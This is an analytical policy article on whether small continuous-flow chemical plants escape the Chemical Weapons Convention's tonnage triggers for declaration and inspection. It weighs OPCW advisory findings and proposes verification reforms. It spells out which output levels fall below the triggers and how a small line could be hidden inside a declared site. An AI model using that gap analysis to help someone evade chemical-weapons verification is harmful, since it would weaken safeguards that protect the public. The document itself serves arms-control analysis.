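Most of the liquid in either a batch or a continuous plant sits in tanks. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Trends in Chemical Production* (2017) records a discussion among industry chemists and the independent experts who advise the organisation's Director-General. Participants noted that a continuous plant running round the clock often matches the capacity of a batch plant with a much smaller reactor, but still has to stock its ingredients and final products.

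In the example, the line runs at 1 millilitre a second, so it takes in 86 litres of liquid a day and puts out the same amount. Storing a week's ingredients and a week's output requires about 1,200 litres of tanks. With the batch vessel in place of the flow reactor, the total would be just under 1,400 litres. Switching to flow therefore shrinks the reactor by a factor of thousands but reduces the total volume of vessels and tanks by only about 12 per cent.

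That estimate probably slightly overstates the space a flow plant needs, because the plant may not have to store every dangerous substance it uses. Parshall and colleagues describe how, after the methyl isocyanate leak at Bhopal in India, industry developed a way to make the chemical only as needed instead of storing large quantities. They also thought that microreactors appeared to make the production of several toxic industrial chemicals safer. A plant that holds less poison at any moment can use smaller safety systems, which also saves space.

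But the example has only one reaction. If a product needs three steps and one must run in a stirred vessel because it forms a solid, the plant still needs about a third of its batch equipment and all of its tanks.

### Passing the triggers

An output of 5 tonnes a year can be above or below the trigger, depending on which list the product is on. The table shows what it takes to pass each trigger within a year, assuming that the line makes 17 kilograms each day it runs and that any additional lines are identical. It leaves out BZ because its triggers are so low that the line would pass them on its first day.

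| Class of product | To pass the declaration trigger | To pass the inspection trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A | One line, in 6 days | One line, in 58 days |
| Schedule 2B | One line, in 58 days | Two lines |
| Schedule 3 | Six lines | 40 lines |
| Unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Six lines | 40 lines |
| Any other unscheduled organic chemical | 40 lines | 40 lines |

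The triggers for Schedule 2 chemicals are low enough to cover a plant of this size. A single line making a Schedule 2A chemical would pass the declaration trigger within a week. For chemicals lower in the table, a company could run several lines without having to report.

The table covers honest producers. It has no row for Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, because only a few small, approved facilities may make them. A government that makes nerve agent in secret won't declare it, whatever the tonnage. The triggers determine which civilian plants the OPCW learns about and can visit, and so how much of the world's adaptable chemical capacity it never sees.

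### How much is enough to matter?

The Convention doesn't define a "militarily significant quantity", an amount large enough to matter in a war. The few published estimates are round numbers.

Parshall and colleagues considered how much of a new poison, of the kind that drug-discovery methods might yield, someone would have to make before it became a threat. They put the quantity at a few tens of kilograms for weapons research or terrorism, and at tens or hundreds of tons for military use.

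The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment had given a similar upper figure nine years earlier. Its *Technical Aspects of Chemical Weapon Proliferation*, a chapter of *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), states that large-scale use in a major conflict would take hundreds of tons of agent, and that smaller quantities could be effective in single engagements of a regional war or to terrorise a city. The chapter gives no figure for these smaller quantities.

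The two estimates agree about major wars. They are harder to compare for smaller-scale uses, because the amount needed depends on the attacker's aim and target. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that well-equipped troops can protect themselves with detectors, masks and protective clothing, though they fight less well as a result, while the same weapons can devastate civilians or a poorly equipped army. Its example was the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, in which Iraqi chemical weapons caused some 50,000 casualties, including about 5,000 deaths, according to Iranian sources. Agents also differ in toxicity, and an attacker loses some of any agent in spreading it. A single figure for "military use" has to average over these differences, which is presumably why Parshall and colleagues gave a range from ten tons to several hundred.

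Old stockpiles are much larger than either estimate. According to the OPCW, Russia finished destroying its 39,967 tonnes in September 2017. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, counts 71,196 tons declared by all members of the Convention. The Cold War powers accumulated these stockpiles over decades for a war between them, so the totals are a poor guide to the smallest amount that would be useful.

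An assassination needs only a tiny amount by comparison. Dan Kaszeta's *Small-Scale Chemical and Biological Production*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that production for killings and small attacks needs so little money, labour and space that it can be easy to conceal.

The treaty also sets one tonne as the most Schedule 1 material that a state may hold for permitted purposes, and as the annual capacity below which a facility falls outside the definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The negotiators evidently accepted that a state could hold less than a tonne of agent, as long as it was open about it. This suggests that the quantity they considered worrying was at the bottom of the range or below it, though they may have chosen one tonne simply because it is a round number.

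The 5-tonne line makes a few tens of kilograms of its harmless product in about two days. It would take two years to make 10 tonnes and 20 years to make 100. Matching the tonnage of Russia's stockpile would take 8,000 years, or one year with 8,000 such lines.

At the scale of terrorism, flow production therefore adds little to what was already possible. One filling of a 100-litre vessel at the same concentration yields 20 kilograms. Every trigger except BZ's is set above that amount, so the tonnage system never covered such quantities of the other chemicals. Participants at the 2002 workshop behind IUPAC's report at first saw terrorists' use of scaled-down equipment as an obvious danger, but Parshall and colleagues record that later discussion brought out difficulties in making chemical weapons in a "backyard" setting.

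At the scale of a major war, the reactor also stops mattering because the plant must handle so much liquid. Twenty lines with a combined reactor volume of 1.2 litres could make 100 tonnes in a year, but they would take in about 500 cubic metres of liquid, or 25 road tankers of 20 tonnes each, and leave about 400 tonnes of solvent to deal with. Recycling the solvent or using a more concentrated stream would reduce the tanker traffic, but both would help a batch plant just as much.

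The case for worry is strongest in between, at roughly 10 to 50 tonnes a year. That amount is militarily useful by IUPAC's range, and two to ten lines could produce it. For a Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemical, it is mostly below the declaration triggers and always below the inspection triggers.

### An output trigger is not a measure of size

Flow production doesn't cause the gap in that middle range, however. The triggers don't depend on equipment, so 25 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical goes undeclared whether it comes from a rack of small reactors or from batch vessels. The Convention's drafters set the trigger at 30 tonnes when nearly everyone made such quantities in batches. If 25 tonnes is too much to leave undeclared, the trigger was already too high when the treaty took effect in 1997, because a batch plant could make that much then.

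Microreactors weaken the clues that outsiders use to estimate a plant's output. At 20 per cent concentration, a 100-litre vessel makes 3 tonnes a year if it is filled 150 times and 18 tonnes if it is filled 900 times, so someone who finds the vessel can estimate its output to within a factor of six. The volume of a microreactor is almost no evidence of its output, because a 60-millilitre channel makes half a tonne a year if the reaction takes ten minutes and 30 tonnes if it takes ten seconds.

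The pumps and tanks are still evidence of how much a plant can make. A pump that delivers at most 1 millilitre a second can't move more than 31.5 cubic metres of liquid a year, whatever it is attached to. An inspector inside the building can read the pump's rating and count the drums. Satellite images can't show either, and a plant that makes 5 tonnes a year may have nothing visible outside.

Size was never a very good clue to purpose. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1993, before microreactors were on sale, that equipment and ingredients don't reliably distinguish legitimate from illicit production, because so many of them have civilian uses. Analysts had to combine several kinds of evidence, from satellite images to defectors. The office put more faith in chemical residues, which can survive for weeks and sometimes years after production stops, and sensitive instruments can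 detect them at a few parts per trillion. A smaller reactor doesn't remove that evidence, but inspectors can find it only if they know about the site and have access to it.

A small line could also be inside a large site that the OPCW already knows about. *Trends in processing and manufacturing that will affect implementation* (2002), published alongside IUPAC's report, describes tiny reactors making significant quantities of toxic chemicals in a very small part of a larger production facility. Tanks and lorries would not look suspicious there, and five tonnes is half a per cent or less of the output of a site in the 1,000 to 10,000 tonne range. The paper adds that new catalysts and automated control let plants release fewer of the emissions that might otherwise alert inspectors. This use of a small line seems more convincing than the hidden workshop, since it gets round the storage problem.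 However, inspectors may visit a declared site, and a residue there would be hard to explain.

### Speed and the number of capable sites

Small reactors could also speed up breakout, a rapid move from complying with the treaty to producing weapons. Parshall and colleagues wrote that microreactors make it much easier and faster to scale up a process from the laboratory to industry. A company with one line that works can build nineteen more like it, each with its own pumps, instead of redesigning the reaction for a larger vessel.

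How much time that saves depends on the alternative. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a state could convert a suitable commercial plant to weapons production in weeks to months, and more easily if the plant was built to make several products. Nearly all of these multipurpose plants were batch plants. Parshall and colleagues likewise considered flexible batch facilities much easier to convert to weapons production than the big continuous plants that make bulk chemicals, and they presented automated microreactors as enhancing this existing threat. A state that already has a multipurpose batch plant would gain little from waiting for flow equipment.

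Besides producing the agent, a state needs munitions, a way to fill them, a delivery system and trained troops, and a smaller reactor speeds up none of these. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, does conclude that fielding a new chemical weapon now takes less time and effort, particularly in the early stages, partly because manufacturers can take shortcuts between research and full-scale production. That fits the arithmetic here, since flow should save most on a chemical that nobody has made in bulk before and least on the old agents that states produced by the thousand tonnes.

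The effect on the number of capable sites is the hardest to measure. A trigger depends on how much a plant has made, but a flow line's output can rise substantially without new equipment. The example line makes 1.4 tonnes a year on a single daytime shift and would make 5 tonnes if it ran around the clock for 80 per cent of the year. A batch plant can add shifts too, but it needs more workers for every extra batch, whereas a computer can control a flow line's pumps overnight. If small automated lines make it profitable to produce a few tonnes of many different chemicals, more sites will have equipment that could make something dangerous while their output, declared or not, stays low.

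There is little evidence that this has happened. Governments don't report plants below the triggers to the OPCW, so no international count of them exists. Most participants at the OPCW's 2017 workshop thought that small, flexible, modular equipment gave more opportunity for illicit work. But they also noted an opposite trend, in which automation and built-in safety requirements can make commercial plants more transparent and less flexible. Kerry Gilmore, a flow chemist at Germany's Max Planck Institute of Colloids and Interfaces, told the same meeting that manufacturers still made virtually all drug ingredients, and small molecules in general, in batches. So in 2017, the sites that could switch products quickly while staying under the triggers were overwhelmingly batch plants.

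## Who has warned about small continuous plants, and how strong is their case?

Some of the people who built microreactors were among the first to warn about them. In the summer of 2002, chemists and engineers met in Bergen, Norway, at a workshop that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) held to advise the OPCW. IUPAC wrote its report, which contains the 30-ton estimate, for the Convention's first review conference, due in April 2003. The Convention's members hold these conferences about every five years and must consider new science and technology at them.

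Policy analysts, industry chemists and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board have since added their own warnings. Some describe a terrorist with a suitcase and others a government that wants to rearm quickly, and evidence for one of these dangers does little to support the other.

### The suitcase plant

The boldest claim at Bergen was that a complete set-up for making chemicals could shrink to the size of a suitcase or even a shoebox. Löwe, Hessel and Mueller (2002) argued this in *Microreactors. Prospects already achieved and possible misuse*, and said it might help terrorists and anyone else making chemical agents in secret. All three worked at an institute in Mainz, Germany, that designed microreactors. They spoke less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and thought nobody could still assume that the dangers of handling poisons would deter terrorists.

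Making a microreactor took great skill in 2002. But the machining techniques were already common around the world, so they expected that an ordinary workshop would eventually be able to make one, and that nobody could stop a terrorist organisation from getting one. With basic chemistry and advice from the internet, someone could use it to make some scheduled chemicals outside a laboratory. They wrote that a pocket-sized plant "cannot be monitored or detected".

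The evidence for that last claim is thin. The paper has a picture of a suitcase plant, but Löwe and colleagues explain that it shows "placebo equipment" with no realistic engineering behind it. They don't estimate what such a plant could make or describe any attempt to detect one. They also write that complete miniature plants still lacked standard connectors between parts, and that there were few small devices for separating a pure product from the mixture that leaves the reactor. They expected engineers to solve both problems.

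Their prediction about workshops has held up well. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023), before 2016 only experts could make flow reactors to the necessary standard, but now people can 3D-print small ones easily and affordably.

Storage weakens the claim about detection. Suppose a suitcase has room for 60 litres of containers, half for ingredients and half for product. At 1 millilitre a second and a concentration of 20 per cent, the ingredients would last a little over eight hours and yield 6 kilograms of a harmless product. Reaching 5 tonnes in a year would take more than 800 refills. A portable plant might therefore matter for a murder or a small attack, but one that supplied an army would need a steady stream of deliveries, which are much harder to hide than a suitcase.

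### Microreactors and multipurpose plants

The workshop as a whole was more concerned with factories. Its 79 participants came from 34 countries, and 27 of them represented governments. They heard 21 talks, then split into four discussion groups. Parshall and colleagues wrote up the groups' conclusions.

The participants saw new ways of making chemicals as a more worrying technical challenge to the Convention than newly discovered poisons. They thought new poisons would change little, because chemists already knew of many that the schedules leave out, but new production methods could help a country hide illegal work or break out of the Convention quickly.

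Concern about microreactors added to an older concern about multipurpose batch plants. Parshall and colleagues expected new production technologies to appear mostly at "other chemical production facilities", where inspectors mainly walk round and talk to staff during short visits. They thought such inspections would work only if the inspectors could recognise the new equipment. Parshall and colleagues also warned that cleaner processes, which use less solvent and leave less waste, may make illicit production harder to detect.

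The evidence for this was mostly expert judgement. Several types of microreactor were already on sale, and one drug process had saved money by using them. The discussion groups discussed at length whether such reactors could make chemical weapons in secret, but the report contains no agreed estimate of the risk.

The link between microreactors and multipurpose plants was also weaker than it looked, because in 2002 the plants that could easily switch products used batch vessels. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018) notes that industrial flow systems are typically large and dedicated to one product.

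Flow equipment has become more flexible since then, at least in laboratories. In 2017 Kerry Gilmore told the OPCW's workshop on chemical production that nobody yet had a continuous method for making a varied range of small molecules in several steps. He was working on one that used reaction modules chemists could link together, so that a single system made several medicines. By 2023 the Board could cite a robotic flow platform that had made 15 small molecules of medical interest, with AI helping to plan the steps. But the Board still listed the modules' limited versatility among the barriers to commercial use. So the kind of flexible flow equipment that would justify the Bergen warning exists in laboratories, but there is much less sign of it in factories.

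### Policy analysts

IUPAC published further reports on the subject in 2008 and 2013, and weapons policy researchers had also taken it up by then. Tuan Nguyen wrote about microreactors and chemical weapons proliferation in *Science* in 2005. Amy Smithson contributed a chapter on chemical micro process devices to a 2012 book about dual-use technologies. In 2019 Cyrus Jabbari and Philipp Bleek examined microfluidics, the handling of liquids in tiny channels, in a paper that also covered biological and nuclear weapons. These arguments concern what the technology could make easier, so they depend on the same engineering questions about output, solids and storage as the Bergen papers.

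Dan Kaszeta's paper for RUSI concluded that small-scale production can already be easy to conceal. If that is right, a terrorist gains little extra concealment from a microreactor. This strengthens the warning about small attacks but weakens the part of it that concerns new technology.

### The Zagreb workshop

A much fuller discussion took place at a workshop in Zagreb, Croatia, from 3 to 5 October 2017. The Scientific Advisory Board held it, with money from the European Union, to gather material for its report to the 2018 review conference. The speakers included Gilmore, OPCW staff, and managers from drug and fine chemical companies. The programme ended with four open discussions.

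The majority view that small, modular equipment gives more opportunity for illicit work came from one of these. The OPCW's report of the meeting gives no count of who held that view and no reason for it at that point, but the discussion in an earlier session suggests a reason. Tony Bastock, chairman of the British firm Contract Chemicals, had said that successful companies making chemicals to order often work at scales from kilograms to tonnes. Participants noted that many of these companies set up their plants around particular customers, which limits how easily they can switch to making something else. They thought the risk of someone secretly making toxic chemicals was higher at the scale of kilograms or less, because equipment of that size is more flexible and modular. They added that this assumed someone who wanted to cause harm rather than build up a large stockpile.

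If the majority assumed the same scale, as seems likely, their view was mainly a warning about terrorism and assassination. It would then only weakly support the idea that a state could arm itself using a rack of small reactors, and it would have little to do with the tonnage triggers, nearly all of which are far above a few kilograms.

In the last discussion, participants remarked that inspections often focus on traditional batch manufacture. An inspector who expects stirred tanks could overlook a small continuous reactor. The participants answered this concern themselves by noting that such a plant would still need to store its ingredients and products.

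This is a good answer to the fear that a continuous plant is invisible, since an inspector who sees tanks and drums can ask what they are for. It works less well at a large site full of tanks, where the inspector has to know which equipment belongs to which product. Inspectors lack training in this, but it would be fairly cheap to provide. The workshop's first piece of advice was that the OPCW should keep its knowledge of production methods up to date, so that its staff can recognise an unusual process.

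Participants also asked how the Convention would deal with mobile plants, but left the question open. Governments declare plants by site and address, so a production unit on a lorry would fit the system awkwardly, though it would still need supplies wherever it went.

The workshop's session on highly active drug ingredients gave some support to the claim that outsiders can't recognise a modern plant. These ingredients are effective in very small doses and can therefore be dangerous to the workers who make them. When companies squeeze new facilities for these ingredients onto existing sites, they may put the tanks and pipes underground or behind walls, so the plant looks like a normal building from the outside and satellite images would reveal very little. But they do this because space is short, and a batch plant in the same building would look no different from a flow plant.

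Participants countered the fear of secrecy by pointing to the greater transparency of modern commercial plants, which comes partly from their records. Business software links production to orders and stock, and regulators increasingly require producers to share what they know about their chemicals. An inspector who suspected diversion could compare what a company had bought with what it had made. If a plant took in 10 tonnes of an ingredient and could account for only 8, the manager would have to explain the missing 2 tonnes.

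The participants acknowledged that this reply has limits. Inspectors need technical knowledge to interpret such information, and without it they might miss unusual practices at small and less transparent operations. The participants also accepted that nobody can prevent all clandestine activity. Records are probably most useful against misuse by a few employees of a regulated company. They are less useful if the owner or the government is responsible for the misuse, and a secret workshop may not keep any.

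**Expertise.** Participants doubted that novices could run advanced equipment safely. Plants for highly active drug ingredients need trained and skilled operators, especially for cleaning and maintenance, and the OPCW's report says that untrained people wouldn't find the equipment easy to use. Fine chemical makers also have to devote more resources to maintenance and safety as their technology becomes more sophisticated and their products more active, and some decide against new equipment for that reason.

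Flow reactors also have their own hazards. The participants discussed whether the laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW could use flow reactors to make tiny reference quantities of toxic chemicals. They thought this could be useful but worried about leaks and about solids blocking the channel. These laboratories handle such chemicals routinely, so if even they would need to work out new procedures first, an amateur would be in far more danger. The Board agreed the following year that anyone trying to misuse flow reactors would have to overcome the same problems.

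The need for expertise is a serious obstacle for a small group of amateurs but a minor one for a state, which can hire engineers. Automation may be reducing that obstacle for everyone. In April 2025 Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who chaired the Board's working group on AI, told the Board that large language models can generate a synthesis route for a specific chemical and that automated equipment can then make it, with no human intervention from start to finish. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) records this as an answer to a member's question and gives no worked example. She was describing automated synthesis in general, not weapons production in microreactors, and people still have to buy, assemble, load and repair the equipment. Even so, her claim weakens any argument that depends on a skilled chemist being present at every step.

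People should be careful about citing Zagreb as the OPCW's position. The workshop submitted seven outcomes for the Board to consider, and none of them mentions small or modular equipment. The majority view on clandestine work appears in a single sentence in the record of a discussion.

### What the Scientific Advisory Board concluded

The Board has reported to all five review conferences, in 2003, 2008, 2012, 2018 and 2023. In 2012 it advised that changes in production technology would require the OPCW's staff to improve their technical knowledge, and it repeated the advice in 2018.

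The Board's 2018 report has a short section on flow chemistry, mostly about its benefits. The Board thought flow reactors could help laboratories make reference samples, test many reactions quickly and study how toxic chemicals break down. It suggested that the OPCW's own laboratory might consider using them.

The Board warned in a single sentence that using microreactors to reduce the footprint of a system making chemical warfare agents "remains of concern". It then pointed out that ordinary laboratory glassware also has a small footprint. Someone could hide the glassware while preparing a small amount of agent, then take the equipment apart.

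The comparison with glassware greatly weakens the warning, because the Board was in effect saying that, for small amounts, concealment is an old problem. A microreactor's main advantage over a flask is that it can keep running and make far more over time, but the OPCW's 2018 report gives no output figure for a hidden flow plant. The section also omits the tonnage triggers.

The Board did discuss the triggers elsewhere in the same report, but for a different kind of plant. It noted that many facilities make toxic chemicals that may be relevant to the Convention, but in quantities below the declaration triggers. Its examples were highly active drug ingredients and toxins for cosmetic use or cancer treatment. A plant for highly active ingredients can resemble a facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, since both have to keep very dangerous substances from escaping. But patients need so little of the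 drug that the plant may never make enough to be declared.

One of the Board's examples is antibody-drug conjugates, cancer medicines in which an antibody carries a cell-killing chemical to the tumour. Manufacturers make them in reactors of 6 to 600 litres, in batches of up to 3 kilograms. A plant would have to make 10,000 of the largest batches in a year to reach 30 tonnes, the lower of the two declaration triggers for unscheduled organic chemicals. The OPCW's 2018 report therefore recommends that the Board look at the triggers for such plants, repeating advice from a working group on verification that finished in 2015.

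This is the best-supported warning about plants that fall below the triggers, because the plants exist and the Board could name their products. But they fall below the triggers because their products are potent and demand is small, whatever type of reactor they use. A few kilograms of a cancer drug also wouldn't be militarily significant as a weapon. The concern is that their staff have the equipment and skills to handle very toxic chemicals, while the OPCW may not know the plants exist.

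In 2023 the Board wrote that non-State actors could exploit the greater safety and often higher yields of flow reactors to carry out hazardous reactions, "leading to the large-scale production of toxic or energetic materials". This went considerably further than in 2018, when the Board compared microreactors with glassware for making small amounts.

The part about safety is plausible, since a flow reactor holds so little at a time, but the part about large-scale production is harder to accept. The Board didn't say how much it meant by "large-scale", and a group that wanted tonnes would still have to store them. The public version of the report leaves out all references to the scientific literature, so outside readers can't check what the claim rests on. Governments can ask for a version that includes the references.

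The same section lists reasons for doubt, including the difficulty of handling solids in flow systems. The Board expected advances in other fields to solve this and other problems rapidly. It may be right, but forecasts about chemical production have a mixed record. In 2018 the Board acknowledged that industry had adopted biological production of bulk and fine chemicals more slowly than predicted at the third review conference. Participants at Zagreb recalled that few people had foreseen the growth of the Asian chemical industry or the revival of the American industry based on shale gas.

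The Board didn't mention flow reactors in any of its 2023 recommendations, so it evidently didn't treat flow chemistry as an urgent threat. It did ask the OPCW to watch 3D printing and the use of AI and robots to design and make chemicals. Although mobility had been one of the worries at Zagreb, the Board also saw a use for mobile flow systems in destroying chemical weapons where inspectors find them.

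The triggers came up again at the Board's session in April 2025. The OPCW's report on that session recommends considering a workshop on the science of warfare agents, their precursors and other toxic chemicals before the next review conference. The workshop would inform discussions about changing the schedules and about related matters, "such as declaration thresholds". The recommendation doesn't mention small plants or continuous production.

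The Board has expressed concern that microreactors could make a weapons plant smaller, and later that terrorists could use flow reactors to produce toxic materials on a large scale. It has separately warned that some plants handling very toxic chemicals fall below the triggers. The Board did not say in either its 2018 or its 2023 section on flow chemistry that a small continuous plant could make militarily significant amounts while staying below a trigger. One can reach that conclusion for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals by combining the Board's statements with calculations of output, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the Board.

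### Who is hiding the plant?

How much any of these warnings should worry the OPCW depends on who is supposed to be hiding the plant.

Routine declarations were never meant to catch a government's hidden programme, so a microreactor's ability to escape them is not a particular flaw in the tonnage triggers. It is reasonable to worry that a smaller plant may be harder for intelligence agencies to find, which would make a challenge inspection less likely, but lowering the triggers wouldn't help with that.

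Syria is an example of how inspectors can get access to suspect sites without waiting for a factory to pass a tonnage trigger. Its government changed in December 2024. In April 2025 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the Board that the organisation would have to visit more than 100 sites there in the coming months, to verify Syria's declarations and oversee the destruction of any remaining weapons. The change of leadership had brought renewed opportunities for this work, according to the OPCW's report of the session.

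A secret line inside a declared factory is a fairer test of routine verification, because inspectors may visit. By 2017 they had made more than 3,500 visits to industrial sites, according to the OPCW's report on Zagreb. These visits concentrated on declared Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals and on plants that synthesise organic chemicals. Participants pointed out that routine inspections wouldn't consider unscheduled chemicals, even those with a high risk of misuse. So inspectors might miss an unlisted poison mainly because they weren't looking for it, whether it was made in a small flow line or a large batch vessel.

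The worry about honest companies is that somebody could later convert their undeclared plants to weapons production. If small, adaptable flow plants spread, there would be more such sites. The evidence that they are spreading is still weak, since the examples the Board could give in 2018 were plants for potent drugs.

### Has anyone used a microreactor to make a chemical weapon?

There is no publicly documented case of misuse. Löwe and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nobody had reported the use of microreactors to make chemical weapons or for terrorist attacks. The Board described misuse only as a possibility in its 2018 and 2023 sections on flow chemistry and gave no example.

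Terrorists and other non-State actors are among those who have used chemical weapons during this period, so the absence of a case involving a small continuous plant is some evidence against the warnings. Some attackers used toxic industrial chemicals such as chlorine. Industry makes chlorine in bulk, so nobody needs a secret reactor to produce it. The OPCW's 2023 report describes non-State actors as often opportunistic, using whatever resources they have to hand. Such a group has little reason to develop a new flow process if it can steal or buy a poison, or make a small amount in a flask.

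Past attacks are a poorer guide to what governments might do. A state has more time and money to spend on a difficult process, and the public record might not show a secret programme that had used microreactors successfully.

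## What can be changed so that chemical verification keeps up?

The fullest set of proposals came from a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board that met six times between 2013 and 2015. The OPCW's *Verification* (2015) contains the group's 18 recommendations. The group was less concerned with flow reactors than with plants of any kind that can easily switch products or that make small amounts of very toxic chemicals. That priority seems right, since most such plants used batch vessels.

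The remedies differ in who has to agree to them. The OPCW can train its inspectors if it has the money, but it needs its member states' agreement to change a tonnage trigger.

### Lower triggers

The obvious remedy is to lower the tonnage triggers. If the declaration trigger for Schedule 3 chemicals fell from 30 tonnes to 10, an honest company making 25 tonnes a year would have to report it. That would close much of the gap between roughly 10 and 50 tonnes, where there is most reason to worry. For unscheduled organic chemicals, the 200-tonne trigger would have to fall by a factor of 40 to cover a single line making 5 tonnes a year.

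However, the same inspectors would then have more sites to cover. By April 2015, 80 countries had declared 4,417 "other chemical production facilities", and inspectors had visited about 1,400 of them since the Convention took effect. The treaty's annual cap on inspections of lower-risk sites also rises more slowly than the number of sites, and stops at 20 per country, as the table shows.

| Lower-risk sites declared | Most inspections in a year | Highest share of sites inspected |
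|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

If a country went from 400 sites to 800, each site's chance of a visit would therefore halve, even if the OPCW had the budget to use its full allowance. Declarations are useful without inspections, because the OPCW at least learns that a plant exists. But each one means paperwork for a company and its government, and nobody knows how many more plants a lower trigger would cover.

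Many governments don't enforce the present triggers. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's Director of Verification, told the Board's working group on AI in April 2025 that almost a third of member states had no national law to enforce their obligations. She said this had led to significant underreporting, particularly by states with sizeable chemical industries (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). A company that doesn't report 300 tonnes today is unlikely to report 20 tonnes if the trigger is lowered. In countries without such a law, passing one would probably improve verification more than changing the trigger would.

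The 2015 working group preferred to vary the rules by product. It advised governments to stop declaring plants that make only products like urea, methanol or soap, because such plants offer little scope for conversion. A plant that later switched to a product outside the exemption would have to be declared again. The group wanted to keep pesticide plants under verification because they can be highly versatile.

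It also asked the Board and the member states to reconsider the triggers for "highly relevant" chemicals, such as powerful opioids and the toxins in some cancer drugs. It didn't suggest a figure, and choosing one would be hard. Some of these plants make a few kilograms at a time, so a trigger that included them would have to be set in kilograms. If that trigger applied to every organic chemical, it would also cover many research laboratories. It would have to be limited to certain kinds of product, and governments would have to agree on which ones.

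That combination is better than a general cut because the exemptions would free some of the effort that the extra declarations need. It would still miss anyone who hides a plant.

### Triggers based on capacity or equipment

A trigger based on capacity would cover plants that could make far more than they do, including automated lines that might quickly raise their output by running at night.

The difficulty is deciding which chemical to measure capacity for. The Convention defines capacity for a specific chemical, which works for a plant with one product. A multipurpose plant has a different capacity for each product, and there may be no reliable figure for a chemical it has never made.

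Equipment is easier to count, but reactor volume is the wrong measure for flow plants. A 100-litre trigger, for example, would cover many small batch workshops but miss flow lines with a larger output. Pumping capacity would be a better measure because it limits how much liquid a plant can process. But it doesn't show what the plant makes, and a trigger low enough to include a 5-tonne line would also cover a lot of research and pilot equipment that runs for a few days a year.

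A more modest change would be to keep the present triggers and ask for more detail from the plants that already exceed them. The working group suggested that declarations could state the type of process and the type of plant, neither of which the OPCW currently gets for unscheduled organic chemicals. Two extra boxes on the form, one for multipurpose plants and one for continuous production, would show which sites have flexible equipment and which have flow reactors. This would cost each company little. But the OPCW's 2015 report warns that broad changes to declaration requirements may not be possible in the short term.

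The working group's recommendations don't include a capacity trigger, and neither do the 16 in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the Board's working group on AI completed in March 2026. The idea looks weak as a general replacement for the tonnage triggers, but a question about capacity looks useful and easy to add to a form.

### How governments can change the numbers

Article XV of the Convention provides two ways to change the text. A full amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the member states support it. A majority of all members must then vote in favour with none against, so a single state can block the amendment. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it.

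The second way is a simplified procedure for purely technical or administrative changes to the annexes. A government sends its proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it and passes it to the other members. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Executive Council recommends for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no member state objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. A change that meets no objection therefore takes about a year. If any state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.

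The tonnage triggers are in the Verification Annex, so in principle they can be changed through the simplified procedure. A government that opposed a lower trigger could argue that the change wasn't merely technical, because it would put new legal duties on companies. The Conference would then have to settle that question too.

Members have used the procedure for a bigger change than revising a tonnage. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Most of that family wasn't on the schedules, although the general purpose criterion already made its use as a weapon illegal. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one set of additions to Schedule 1, and Russia proposed another. The full Conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, the first time members had added chemicals to the schedules, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

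So governments can change the annexes within two years when an attack draws their attention, even if they disagree about who was responsible. But listing a chemical doesn't immediately make it easy to verify. In 2023 the Board found that little information was publicly available on the new entries, and the OPCW's report that year describes the gaps as a continuing problem for inspection and enforcement. Two years later the Board was still asking for a workshop to collect the technical information, though it noted that more had appeared in the scientific literature.

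Governments can also agree on how to read the existing text. In May 1997 the Conference decided that polymers don't count as discrete organic chemicals, which removed many plastics plants from the system. Such a decision can clarify who has to declare, but it can't lower the threshold from 200 tonnes to 20.

None of the tonnage triggers has changed since 1997, and the history of the working group's advice helps explain why. In August 2015 the Director-General agreed with the group and set out who should act on each recommendation in *The Impact of Developments in Science and Technology* (OPCW, 2015). The Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, could carry out most of them directly. But the member states had to decide whether to change a trigger, after discussion in the "industry cluster", their delegates' forum on industrial verification. The Director-General also assigned the question to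 the Board's report for the 2018 review conference.

In October 2015 the Board's chairman presented the recommendation on triggers to delegates. Timperley (2015), in *Recommendations on verification from the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB)*, paired it with a warning against any unnecessary burden on the chemical industry. The Board's 2018 report then recommended that the Board look at the triggers. The proposal was still at the information-gathering stage about ten years after it was made, when the Board suggested a workshop in April 2025 to provide the science for discussions about the triggers.

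States have understandable reasons to hesitate. The countries with the most chemical plants would do most of the extra reporting, and their companies would bear the cost. Nobody has publicly documented a weapons plant that used the gap, so the danger is hypothetical. Some governments also disagree about what the present rules cover. Browne gave highly active drug ingredients and production using living organisms as examples. It is hard to negotiate a lower threshold for a category when governments disagree about what belongs in it.

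A week after the Board's session, Browne told the working group on AI that advances in synthesis could allow production below the present declaration triggers, which raised doubts about whether a system based on schedules would remain effective. This was an official warning about the triggers, which the Board's passages on flow chemistry don't contain. But she was discussing new technologies generally, and AI and synthetic biology in particular, so her warning can hardly be counted as a finding about microreactors. The working group's final report, eleven months later, doesn't recommend changing any trigger.

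### Choosing sites by risk

Even if the list of declared sites stays the same, the OPCW can choose better which of them to inspect, as it already does to some extent. Companies report their products under broad group codes, and the software that selects sites for inspection gives some codes more weight than others. Inspectors told the OPCW's working group in 2025 that selection also takes account of a site's risk profile, location and time since its last inspection.

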